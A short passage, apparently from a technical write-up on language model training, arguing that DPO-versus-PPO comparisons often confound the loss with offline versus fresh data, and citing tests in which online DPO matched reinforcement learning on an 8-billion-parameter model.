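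Most of these comparisons test DPO on a fixed dataset against PPO on new responses, so they don't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, where both methods used new responses, online DPO performed about as well as reinforcement learning. Any disadvantage to DPO from the limited capacity of their 8-billion-parameter model was too small to detect.
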